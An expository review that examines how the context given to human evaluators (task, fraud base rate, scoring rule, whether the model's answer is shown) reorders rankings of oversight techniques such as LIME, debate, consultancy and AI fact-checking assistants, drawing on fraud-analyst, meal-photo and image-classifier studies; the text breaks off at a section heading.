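# How the context given to human evaluators reorders rankings of oversight techniques

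## Oversight techniques, human evaluators and the context they are given

An oversight technique is a method meant to help people judge an AI system or its outputs. Some techniques explain why a model gave its answer. Others give the person an AI assistant, or have two AI systems argue in front of a judge. They are needed more as AI systems produce work that the people responsible for it cannot easily check. To test whether a technique helps, researchers usually have people, called evaluators, use it, then count how often those evaluators judge correctly. Some studies use an AI model as the evaluator instead.

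Putting several oversight techniques through the same test produces a ranking. Besides the technique, evaluators always get a question to answer, and they may also get the model's own answer or the document the model was working from. This material is the context, and a ranking obtained in one context may not hold in another.

### Four techniques

A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method for producing these scores. In one example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME gives the doctor a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count toward the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To get the weights, LIME makes many copies of the input with parts removed, runs the model on each copy, and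 fits a simple linear model to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. Attributions can expose a bad model. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Atheism" and "Christianity" and got 94% of held-out posts right, but LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant built at Google DeepMind for raters, people paid to grade AI outputs. The raters judged whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's language model, was accurate. The assistant splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a final rating. The experimenters could show or withhold each part, so the assistant covers a family of techniques.

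In a debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people about science fiction stories that the debaters could read in full but the judge could not. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. This information asymmetry stands in for an AI system knowing more than its supervisor.

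Consultancy is debate with one debater removed: one AI system or person argues for a single answer, and the judge decides whether it is right. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultants' answers at random, so half the time the consultants defended a wrong one. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. The random assignment is artificial, however, because ordinary models are not instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time, and Michael and colleagues describe their version as a worst case.

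### How a comparison works

Each version of the help that a study tests is called an arm. Jain and colleagues ran ten arms with different raters in each, about 72 on average. Raters in one arm worked unaided as a baseline, so that comparing the other arms' scores with theirs would show how much the help changed them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly defines the behavioral value of an explanation as the average difference in accuracy between people who have it and people who do not. Some experimenters add an arm with a placebo explanation, a random or irrelevant one, to test whether the content matters.

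Oversight techniques are usually ranked by accuracy, though Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, also timed their evaluators, who were fraud analysts. In the best of Jain's arms on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, raters saw only search results and quoted evidence. They got 73.3% right, significantly better than both unaided raters and raters who saw two versions of the assistant's output arguing for opposite ratings. Most of the other arms were statistically indistinguishable from no help. Real rankings tend to have one or two winners and a large tie.

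A poorly matched baseline can reverse the apparent effect of assistance. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, scored each question by the most common answer among its raters. On one dataset, ratings from earlier work were accidentally included in the unassisted arm, giving it 7.26 answers per question against roughly 3.15 in the assisted arms. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the unassisted arm looked stronger for that reason alone, and the apparent effect of assistance was reversed until the researchers removed the extra ratings.

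Another option is to ask evaluators for their judgment before and after the debate or consultancy, so that they serve as their own baseline. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this with 507 human judges across the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Debate ranked higher by about 9 points on final accuracy and about 19 on improvement, and the margins differ because the debate group started with lower accuracy. Results for AI judges in the same project were less consistent. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop did not reach conventional statistical significance. A ranking obtained with AI judges is therefore weak evidence of how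 people would rank the same techniques.

### Three levels of evaluation

Studies also differ in how close they come to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels for explanations:

- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Some formal property stands in for quality, for instance how few features an explanation uses.
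- Human-grounded evaluation puts people, often laypeople, on a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. How well they can make that prediction is the explanation's simulatability.
- Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help.

Each level on the list costs more than the one before, and much work stops at the middle level. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, a 2026 paper, respondents saw up to six explanations of how a model had recognized an animal in a photograph and picked up to two favorites, without seeing the names of the methods. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue that asking people which explanation is "better" means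 little unless they know what the explanation is for. They also cite evidence that simulatability tests predict success on real tasks poorly. A method that ranks first at the middle level therefore still needs to be tested with users.

Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large matrix with a row for each real-world task and a column for each method, where each cell holds the method's performance on that task. If one method scored best in every row, the choice of task would not change which method ranked first. Nobody has filled in the matrix, and each cell would be expensive to fill.

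### What counts as context

Context here means everything an evaluator is given or told besides the technique itself, including the task. Liao and colleagues use "context" more narrowly, to mean a user's objective in seeking an explanation, such as debugging a model.

The scoring rule matters as well as the wording of the task. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by the score log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally put on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Raising p from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the score, well above the 0.05 penalty for another round, but raising it from 95% to 98% adds only about 0.045. A steeper penalty would presumably favor whichever technique informs the judge in fewer rounds. The task also sets the base rate, the share of cases that belong to the class evaluators are looking for.

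Evaluators may or may not see the model's answer, and they may see the classes' real names or neutral ones. These choices matter because of label leakage, where an explanation reveals the model's answer but nothing about how the model reached it. If the answer is hidden and evaluators have to guess it, a leaky explanation will score very well.

Evaluators can also be given hints. Someone inspecting the newsgroup classifier could be told to watch for words unrelated to religion, or left to notice "Posting" unprompted. Access to source material can vary too, and a judge with the whole story and plenty of time might not need debaters.

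Another factor is how often the AI errs and what evaluators are told about it. Jain's fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of the low-confidence ones. A high error rate creates more opportunities for over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answer when the evaluator would have done better alone.

Last, evaluators bring their own knowledge and beliefs, which the experimenter controls only indirectly, by choosing whom to recruit and which questions to ask. Michael chose obscure fiction, which kept judges' initial probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

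An item shown to evaluators is part of the technique if it differs between the techniques being compared, and part of the context if it stays the same for all of them. Jain and colleagues treated the display of the AI's rating as part of the assistant and varied it from arm to arm. The rating would be context if another team showed it to everyone and varied only the explanation.

### Reversals, changes in size, and averages

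Suppose evaluators try techniques A and B in two contexts, without the source text and with it. Each row of the table below is a separate two-by-two experiment, with invented accuracies in percent.

| Pattern | A, no source | B, no source | A, with source | B, with source | A's lead, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 70 | 62 | 64 | 72 | +8 → −8 |
| Change in size | 70 | 62 | 73 | 71 | +8 → +2 |
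| No change | 70 | 62 | 76 | 68 | +8 → +8 |

In a reversal, A beats B in one context and loses to it in the other. In a change in size, A's lead shrinks or grows but A stays ahead, so anyone choosing between the two would still pick A. In the bottom row, the source text raises everyone's accuracy by six points, so the context affects accuracy but not the comparison.

Averaged over the two contexts, both techniques in the reversal row score 67%. A reader given only that figure would conclude that they are equal, although they differ by 8 points in each context. The tie also depends on having equal numbers of cases in each context. If a share w of the cases comes without the source, A's average lead is 8w − 8(1 − w), or 16w − 8 points. A leads by 4 points when three quarters of the cases come without the source, and B leads by 4 when only one quarter do. Two groups of researchers could therefore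 honestly report opposite winners because they sampled the contexts in different proportions.

Shi and colleagues report a real case in which the ranking changed with the dataset, using data from 416 raters on eight datasets. One of their assistants offered raters up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy was similar with the assistant (61.7%) and without it (62.5%), but accuracy with the assistant was more than 30 points higher on a dataset about bias and fairness and 26.3 points lower on one made of factual search questions. The causes are uncertain because the researchers collected each condition in a separate study and could not establish that raters were randomly assigned. The assistant also had no web search, a serious handicap on search questions.

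Rankings can also reverse within a single dataset. When Jain's AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and ratings scored 86%, against 79.3% for raters who saw only search results and evidence. When it was wrong, raters who saw the fuller version scored significantly below the 61.5% that people scored unaided, while those who saw only search results and evidence scored 64.0%. Which form of assistance is better therefore depends on whether the AI is right, which raters cannot observe, and which is better overall depends on how often the AI errs.

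### Evidence from one study and from several

Some evidence comes from studies that vary the context. If experimenters randomly assign evaluators to a technique and a context and keep everything else fixed, they can attribute a change in the ranking to the context, allowing for chance. A weaker design compares groups of evaluators within one study. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment on COVID-19 claims in which debate led consultancy by about 10 points overall and by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs. Debate led in every belief group, so the groups differed in the size of its lead but not in the ranking. Experimenters cannot randomly assign beliefs, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

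Other evidence comes from comparing separate studies. In the research on debate, as Carro and colleagues summarize it, debate seems to beat consultancy when the debaters can read a text hidden from the judge. Without that asymmetry, it does not seem to consistently beat judges who answer directly. The hidden text could explain this pattern, but the experiments also differ in the length of the debates, in whether people or AI models argued and judged, and in whether debate was compared with consultancy or with no help at all, and any of these could explain it instead.

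Comparisons within a study are therefore stronger than comparisons across studies, but they can still be confounded. Michael and colleagues found that debate clearly outperformed consultancy when humans did the arguing, but found no difference when GPT-4 did. They added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through data collection, so the judges' growing experience may have affected the results.

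## Choosing the task, the case mix and the measure of success

Anyone comparing oversight techniques has to choose the evaluators' task, the cases they will review and the measure used to rank the techniques. Two studies of online fraud illustrate how much these choices matter. In both, the same three professional analysts reviewed orders from the same merchant with the same three explanation methods. Yet the analysts were most accurate without any model output in the first study and least accurate without it in the second.

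### Two studies with the same analysts

The merchant's model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It gives each order a fraud risk score between 0 and 1000. The system approves orders that score under 500 and declines those over 617, and analysts review the ones in between, along with a few that the merchant's own rules flag. The analysts therefore work mostly on orders whose scores don't clearly indicate whether they are fraudulent, and nearly all the scores they see fall in a narrow band.

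Jesus and colleagues asked the analysts to accept or decline 1,300 of these orders, chosen so that about half were fraudulent. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the order data, such as addresses, payment details and purchase history, for 200 orders. In the second, they saw the data and the model's score for another 200. In the third, they saw the data, the score and an explanation of the score, with 300 orders for each of three explainers: LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeSHAP divides the score among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory. TreeInterpreter follows an order down each decision tree and credits the features at which the prediction shifts. Every explanation listed six features in the same format, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

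The analysts got 62.0% right with data alone and 51.0%, about chance level, when the score was added. The explainers then raised accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) reran the experiment after changing the features they thought had made it unlike the analysts' ordinary work. Four of them had also written the first study.

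| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent orders | 50%, by design | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' choices | Accept or decline | Accept, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Arms | Data, score, three explainers | The same five, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
| Orders per arm | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy and related rates | Percent Dollar Regret, a money-based measure |
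| Questions after each decision | Explanation arms only | Every arm |
| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

The two new arms were placebos. Random explanations named features picked at random from the model's list, and irrelevant ones named details like the seconds in the order's timestamp.

This time the data-only arm had the lowest accuracy of the seven, at 76.6%, and adding the model's score raised accuracy to 82.2%. The two studies therefore found opposite effects of showing analysts the score. Both differences were significant at the threshold the studies used.

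### How much the fraud rate explains

The fraud rate is the obvious suspect, since it fell from half the orders to about one in seven. Its direct effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. Let π be the share of orders that are fraudulent, TPR the true positive rate (the share of frauds the analysts decline) and FPR the false positive rate (the share of good orders they wrongly decline). Then

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

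Both papers give TPR and FPR for every arm, so readers can recalculate accuracy at the other study's fraud rate and see whether the ranking changes. In the second study, analysts given only the data caught 48.6% of frauds and wrongly declined 18.7% of good orders. At a 50% fraud rate, their accuracy would have been 0.5 × 48.6 + 0.5 × 81.3, or about 65.0%. The table shows the recalculated accuracy for every arm.

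| Arm | First study, as run | First study at 15% fraud | Second study, as run | Second study at 50% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 62.0 | 77.0 | 76.6 | 65.0 |
| Model score | 51.0 | 72.1 | 82.2 | 68.7 |
| LIME | 58.6 | 80.5 | 83.2 | 65.4 |
| TreeSHAP | 59.7 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 63.9 |
| TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 78.1 | 80.9 | 64.2 |
| Random explanation | – | – | 82.7 | 64.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | – | – | 81.2 | 60.2 |

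The two studies still disagree about the score. Analysts do better with data alone in the first study at 15% fraud, and better with the score in the second at 50%. No other fraud rate would change this, because in each study one arm did better on both fraudulent and good orders. In the first study, adding the score led analysts to catch fewer frauds (25.0% against 35.9%) and wrongly decline more good orders (19.6% against 15.7%). In the second, they caught slightly more frauds with the score and wrongly declined far fewer good orders.

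The ranking of data alone against the explainers depends on the fraud rate, because each side does better on one of the two error rates. At 15% fraud, data alone drops from first place to fourth in the first study. At 50%, it climbs from last place to third in the second. In the first study, analysts with data alone caught 8.8 percentage points more of the frauds than they did with LIME, but wrongly declined 5.7 points more of the good orders. The two arms are equally accurate at a fraud rate π of about 39%, where 8.8π = 5.7(1 − π). Data alone is more accurate above that rate and LIME below it. In the second study, the same two arms tie at about 52%. A merchant with 15% fraud would therefore prefer LIME on either study's numbers if accuracy were its goal, but a reader who saw only the first study's headline figures would have concluded the opposite.

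When both studies are put on the same 15% fraud rate, their figures for data alone are within half a point of each other (77.0% and 76.6%), and those for the explainers are within three points. The figures for the score alone are ten points apart, so most of the difference between the studies comes from that arm. The odd result is probably the first study's, where analysts did worse with the score than with data alone or any explainer. They also agreed with each other less in that arm. Jesus and colleagues had the analysts review some orders in common, about an eighth of each sample, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.41 with data alone and −0.02 with the score, although an eighth of 200 is only 25 orders.

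Some of the first study's gap also arose because the two arms drew different shares of fraudulent orders. The published rates imply that about 46% of the orders in the data arm were fraudulent, compared with about 53% in the score arm. The analysts were better at recognizing good orders than frauds, so the arm with more frauds was harder. If half the orders in each arm had been fraudulent, the accuracies would have been about 60.1% and 52.7%, and the gap would have been 7 points instead of the 11 the paper reports.

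This arithmetic assumes the analysts' behavior stays fixed, but a change in case mix could change it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may do badly on a sample that is half fraud. The decline rates fit that idea. With data alone, the analysts declined 25% of orders in the first study (calculated from its published rates) and 22.4% in the second, although fraud was about three times as common in the first. They seem to have kept to their usual expectations of how common fraud would be.

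### What three analysts and a fixed order leave open

If the fraud rate does not explain the conflict over the score, the two studies cannot show what does. The analysts could escalate in only one of the studies, and they had more practice by the second, having already gone through the first study's score and explanation stages. Chance may also have played a part, because the samples were small, particularly the first study's 200 orders per arm.

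Both studies ran the data stage first, then the score stage, then the explanation stage for every analyst, so any drift over time is mixed with the effect of what the analysts saw. Practice alone cannot explain the reversal, since it should have helped the later stage in both studies, and in the first study the later stage went worse. But practice could have enlarged the score's benefit in the second study. The fixed order also makes the explainers harder to compare. Among the second study's explanation arms, TreeSHAP was run first and the placebos last, and analysts took longer with TreeSHAP than with random explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the end.

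With only three analysts, neither team could assign different people to different arms, so both randomized the orders instead. This design allows a comparison of arms for these three people but provides little evidence about other analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues got the same results when they reran their tests with a statistical control for the analyst, so differences between the analysts do not explain the results. They also point out that these three were all the analysts available for the job. Still, the interviews suggest that each arm's average combines quite different habits. One analyst stopped using explanations that did not make sense and worked faster as a result, while another read every explanation carefully and checked it against the data.

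### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy has a more basic problem at the real fraud rate, where an analyst who approved every order without looking would be right 85% of the time. None of the second study's seven arms did that well. Accuracy also treats a missed $20 fraud, a missed $2,000 fraud and a blocked good sale as equal mistakes.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore ranked the arms by Percent Dollar Regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. Each order has a dollar value v, and its contribution depends on what the analyst did with it:

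- Approving a good order earns (1 + λ)v. The first part is the sale and λv is the customer's expected future business. The researchers set λ to 3, after finding that customers came back 2.3 times in a year on average, so the total is 4v.
- Declining a fraud earns nothing and loses nothing.
- Approving a fraud has the weight α = −3, a loss of 3v. The merchant loses the goods, refunds the cardholder and pays a surcharge, and a reputation for lax checks may attract more fraud. The figure of 3 reflects the analysts' advice that a missed fraud is worse than a blocked sale.
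- Declining a good order puts the sale and the customer at risk. The researchers assumed a probability β = 0.5 that the customer would not complete the purchase another way, and δ = 0.1 that the customer would leave for good. The expected loss is (β + δλ)v, or 0.8v.

With these values,

regret = (0.8 × value of good orders declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all good orders).

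(The paper's printed formula adds α to the losses, but α is negative, so its sign has to be flipped.) An escalated order counts as correct, on the assumption that the senior analyst gets it right, but adds 600 seconds to the decision time.

Suppose 15 of 100 orders, each for $100, are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who misses 9 frauds and blocks 7 good orders loses 9 × $300 + 7 × $80 = $3,260, a regret of 9.6%. Approving everything would lose 15 × $300 = $4,500, a regret of 13.2%, even though it is slightly more accurate than the analyst.

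The next table shows the second study's accuracies beside its regrets. Two columns, recalculated from the published rates, show the regret if every order had been worth the same and the decision time without the 600 seconds for each escalation.

| Arm | Accuracy (%) | Regret (%) | Regret with equal order values (%) | Mean time (s) | Mean time without penalty (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 76.6 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 79.2 | 43.8 |
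| Model score | 82.2 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 51.3 | 38.1 |
| LIME | 83.2 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 57.7 | 42.1 |
| TreeSHAP | 81.9 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 67.3 | 48.1 |
| TreeInterpreter | 80.9 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 65.6 | 48.8 |
| Random explanation | 82.7 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 56.3 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 81.2 | 9.7 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 52.6 |

LIME has the highest accuracy of the seven arms and the worst regret. Part of the reason is that analysts caught fewer frauds with LIME than with the score alone (38.7% against 49.3%), and approving a fraud is the costlier mistake. But if all orders had been worth the same amount, LIME would have had the second-best regret. It comes last because of the dollar value of the particular orders the analysts got wrong. The published regret is higher than the equal-value figure for LIME and lower for every other arm. Each arm had roughly 75 frauds, so a few expensive misses could have caused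 this, and nothing suggests that LIME misleads people on large orders in particular.

The differences in regret may all be noise. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between any two arms, even when they varied α from −1 to −6 and λ from 0 to 5. The score's six-point gain in accuracy became only a 0.6-point improvement in regret, because it came almost entirely from blocking fewer good orders, at 0.8v each, while the share of frauds missed hardly moved. On the money measure, the second study therefore gives no reliable ranking, and the random explanations did about as well as the real ones.

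The arms do differ in speed, but that result also depends on a parameter. Analysts escalated 5.9% of orders with data alone and 2.2% with the score. Each escalation carries a 600-second penalty, so this difference accounts for most of the 28 seconds the score appears to save. Without the penalty, the saving is about 6 seconds, and data alone goes from the slowest arm to the third fastest. The penalty is reasonable if a senior analyst's time costs the merchant as much as a junior's, but that is a judgment about the business, and the speed ranking depends on it.

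Ranking the arms by the analysts' opinions gives yet another order. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with data alone, 24% with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The LIME arm, where analysts were most confident, would also have cost the merchant the most. In the first study, however, analysts liked LIME least of the explainers. Jesus and colleagues suspected this was because its explanations were monotonous. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its explanations. The two studies asked different questions, so the analysts' opinion of LIME may not have really changed.

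No formula is likely to define success for these analysts. They told the interviewers that managers regularly change the analysts' goals, and that the pace and criteria in a holiday sales rush differ from those of an ordinary week. A ranking by regret holds for a merchant whose costs resemble those above.

### Predicting the AI and deciding for oneself

The fraud studies kept the task fixed or nearly fixed. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a simulatability task can safely stand in for a real decision.

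Their participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each meal, and it was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Each judgment came with one of two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four other meals that the AI considered similar, and left the viewer to work out the pattern. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized. Each participant saw one kind for half the meals and the other kind for the rest.

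In the first experiment, 183 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, predicted the AI's answer. The page showed them the true fat content, so their knowledge of food did not matter. In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, and the rest saw either a recommendation without explanations or no AI at all.

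| | Predicting the AI | Deciding for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a 5-point scale | Inductive 3.55, deductive 3.40 | Deductive 3.68, inductive 3.44 |
| Preferred by | 62% inductive | 63% deductive |
| Overall accuracy | Tie, 64% each | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Tie, 40% and 41% | Inductive 63%, deductive 48% |

The rankings for trust and preference reversed between the tasks, with significant or borderline differences in each, and the researchers got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. Accuracy did not differ between the explanations on the prediction task, but on the real decision it differed by 15 points in the cases where the AI was wrong. A team that relied on the prediction task would therefore have missed the one difference that matters for catching errors. Even on the real task, a team that chose the version people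 preferred would have picked the one with which they caught fewer errors.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, so people doing that task preferred explanations that were easier to think through, and they rated the inductive ones as less demanding. People deciding about a meal can just glance at the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many of them only skimmed the ingredient lists, and perhaps took the harder-looking explanation as a sign of competence. This is a guess, because the experiments did not measure how closely people read.

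They found some indirect support for this by accident. In a third study, 11 people did the real task in a laboratory while saying their thoughts aloud. The researchers expected them to favor deductive explanations, as the online participants had, but eight preferred the inductive ones, which matches the result from the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them attend to the explanations in a way that people working silently do not. If so, thinking aloud, a standard interview technique, changed the ranking. But if people had no preference either way, eight or more out of 11 would still choose the inductive explanations about one time in nine. These participants were also mostly graduate students.

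The two online experiments also differed in more than the task. The first paid participants $2 and the second $5, and the explanations in the second included the AI's recommendation. Not everyone accepts that the second task was realistic, either. Buçinca and colleagues count it as real because ordinary people might well use a nutrition app. In the AAAI 2024 version of their fraud paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues list the experiment among those that recruited whoever was available instead of experts in the field.

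### Six methods on three image tasks

The problem evaluators work on can change which technique looks best, even when their instructions stay the same. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared six feature attribution methods for image classifiers on three problems, with 1,150 participants from Mechanical Turk. Each method produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that mattered to the classifier.

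The procedure was always the same. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most arms, heatmaps, then predicted the classifier's answers on seven new images without heatmaps. Each method's score, called utility, is roughly its participants' accuracy divided by that of people who trained without heatmaps, averaged over the three rounds. A utility of 1.20 means that accuracy was about 20% higher than with no explanation.

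In the first problem, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves, and participants had to discover that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that most people cannot tell apart. The third used red foxes and kit foxes, which the classifier often confused, and participants had to work out when it would be wrong. For the first and third problems, the researchers chose images so that the classifier was right on half of them, because otherwise people could have scored well just by naming the animal.

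| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Bold figures mark results significantly better than those with no explanation. Grad-CAM was clearly the best method on huskies and wolves, where Saliency tied for last. On the leaves, Saliency tied for first and Grad-CAM ranked in the lower half. No method helped on the foxes.

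Colin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the change. Saliency marks each pixel according to how much a small change in it would alter the classifier's output, producing maps that are fine-grained but noisy. When the classifier relies on something large, like a snowy background, a Saliency map shows it as scattered specks. Grad-CAM produces smooth, blurry patches, which suit a background. The leaf classifier seems to have relied on veins and edges, which blurry patches cannot pick out. SmoothGrad averages Saliency maps over several noisy copies of the image, which reduces the noise in the map, and it did well on both problems.

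The leaves results are weak evidence of a reversal, though. Saliency leads Grad-CAM by 0.03 on leaves but trails it by 0.28 on dogs, and by the last round of the leaves task the two groups had the same accuracy, 82.4%. The paper tests each method against no explanation, but reports no test showing that Saliency beats Grad-CAM on leaves. The safe reading is that Grad-CAM's large advantage vanished. A bigger experiment would be needed to find out whether it became a disadvantage.

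In the fox task, a heatmap can show that the classifier used the ears, but not what about the ears made the difference. The researchers measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and methods were less useful where the regions were more alike. On the foxes, the similarity was high for every method. The researchers would have found all six methods useless if they had tested only the foxes, and a clear winner if they had tested only the husky problem.

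Researchers also have to choose how to combine results across problems. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall because it was the only one to beat the baseline significantly on two problems. Grad-CAM has the highest average utility, though, at 1.11 against 1.09 for SmoothGrad. Someone who knows what kind of fault to look for will find the results for the matching problem more useful than either summary.

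### Clarity, confidence and automatic scores

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) checked whether functionally grounded rankings of explanations agree with what people do. They studied the Shapley value, which TreeSHAP also uses.

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the model's output over all the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.1 with no features, 0.3 with only the amount of an order, 0.2 with only the country and 0.6 with both. The amount adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The country's is 0.2, calculated the same way, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.6.

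"Knowing only the amount" is ambiguous, because the model still needs some value for the country. That value can be zero, the average, or drawn from real data in various ways, and each choice gives a different explanation of the same prediction. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight of these choices. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health. The screen looked the same for all eight, and some cases came without any explanation.

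| Source of the missing values | Sparsity (average rank) | Deletion score | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.97 | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 4.39 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform: random within a range | 5.25 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal: from real cases | 4.40 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal: each feature drawn separately | 4.98 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
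| Conditional: from similar cases | 5.68 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual: from altered cases with another outcome | 5.17 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional: from cases in a chosen output range | 2.15 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The first two measures are computed without human reviewers, and lower is better on both. Sparsity reflects how much an explanation concentrates on a few features. The deletion score reflects how quickly the model becomes unsure as one removes the explanation's top-ranked features. The other three columns are odds ratios from the human reviews, and higher is better. Accuracy and confidence are relative to giving no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average of all eight versions.

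The best version depends on the measure. The filtered conditional version was the sparsest and the zero version had the best deletion score, yet users found those two the least clear. They found the joint-marginal version the clearest, though its automatic scores were unremarkable, and they were most confident with the conditional version. No version was best for accuracy, which is the reason to have explanations. The odds ratios range from 0.76 to 1.19, with standard errors of 0.14 to 0.23, and none differs significantly from 1.

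Explanations that raise confidence without changing accuracy are a worry in fraud review, because a confident reviewer has less reason to escalate or look again. The researchers take the result as a warning about automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. The second fraud study had found the same effect with LIME and TreeInterpreter, but the extra confidence did not change how often analysts escalated.

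The audit ranks the eight versions separately for each measure, but not for each task. Its statistical model allows some datasets to be harder than others, but estimates a single effect for each version across all five datasets. If the joint-marginal version helped reviewers on credit applications and hurt them on card fraud, the two effects would partly cancel, and the published odds ratio would be near 1.

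## Showing or hiding the model's answer and the class names

Researchers also have to decide what evaluators see when they make each judgment. For example, a team might want to know which kind of explanation best helps people understand a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. At test time, the team can show evaluators the classifier's answer with an explanation, the explanation without the answer, or just the biography. It can also show the professions' real names or replace them with labels like "Class_0". Under each arrangement, evaluators can score well without learning anything about the classifier.

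| On the screen at test time | Evaluators' task | How to score well without understanding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Biography, answer and explanation | Say whether the answer is right | Accept every answer, or judge the biography unaided |
| Biography and explanation | Guess the answer | Read the answer off the explanation |
| Biography only, real class names | Guess the answer | Name the person's true profession |
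| Biography only, anonymous class names | Guess the label | Work out from earlier explanations which profession each label stands for, then pick the true one |

If the model is wrong on half the cases, as in two of Colin and colleagues' image problems, an evaluator who accepts every answer or always names the true profession scores only 50%. However, explanations can still leak the answer.

Shortcuts affect the ranking because some techniques make them easier than others. An explanation containing the word "dentist" greatly helps someone guess the answer from the explanation or work out what "Class_0" means. It helps much less when the answer is already shown. The technique that ranks first can therefore change from one row of the table to another.

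### Judging one answer or choosing among four

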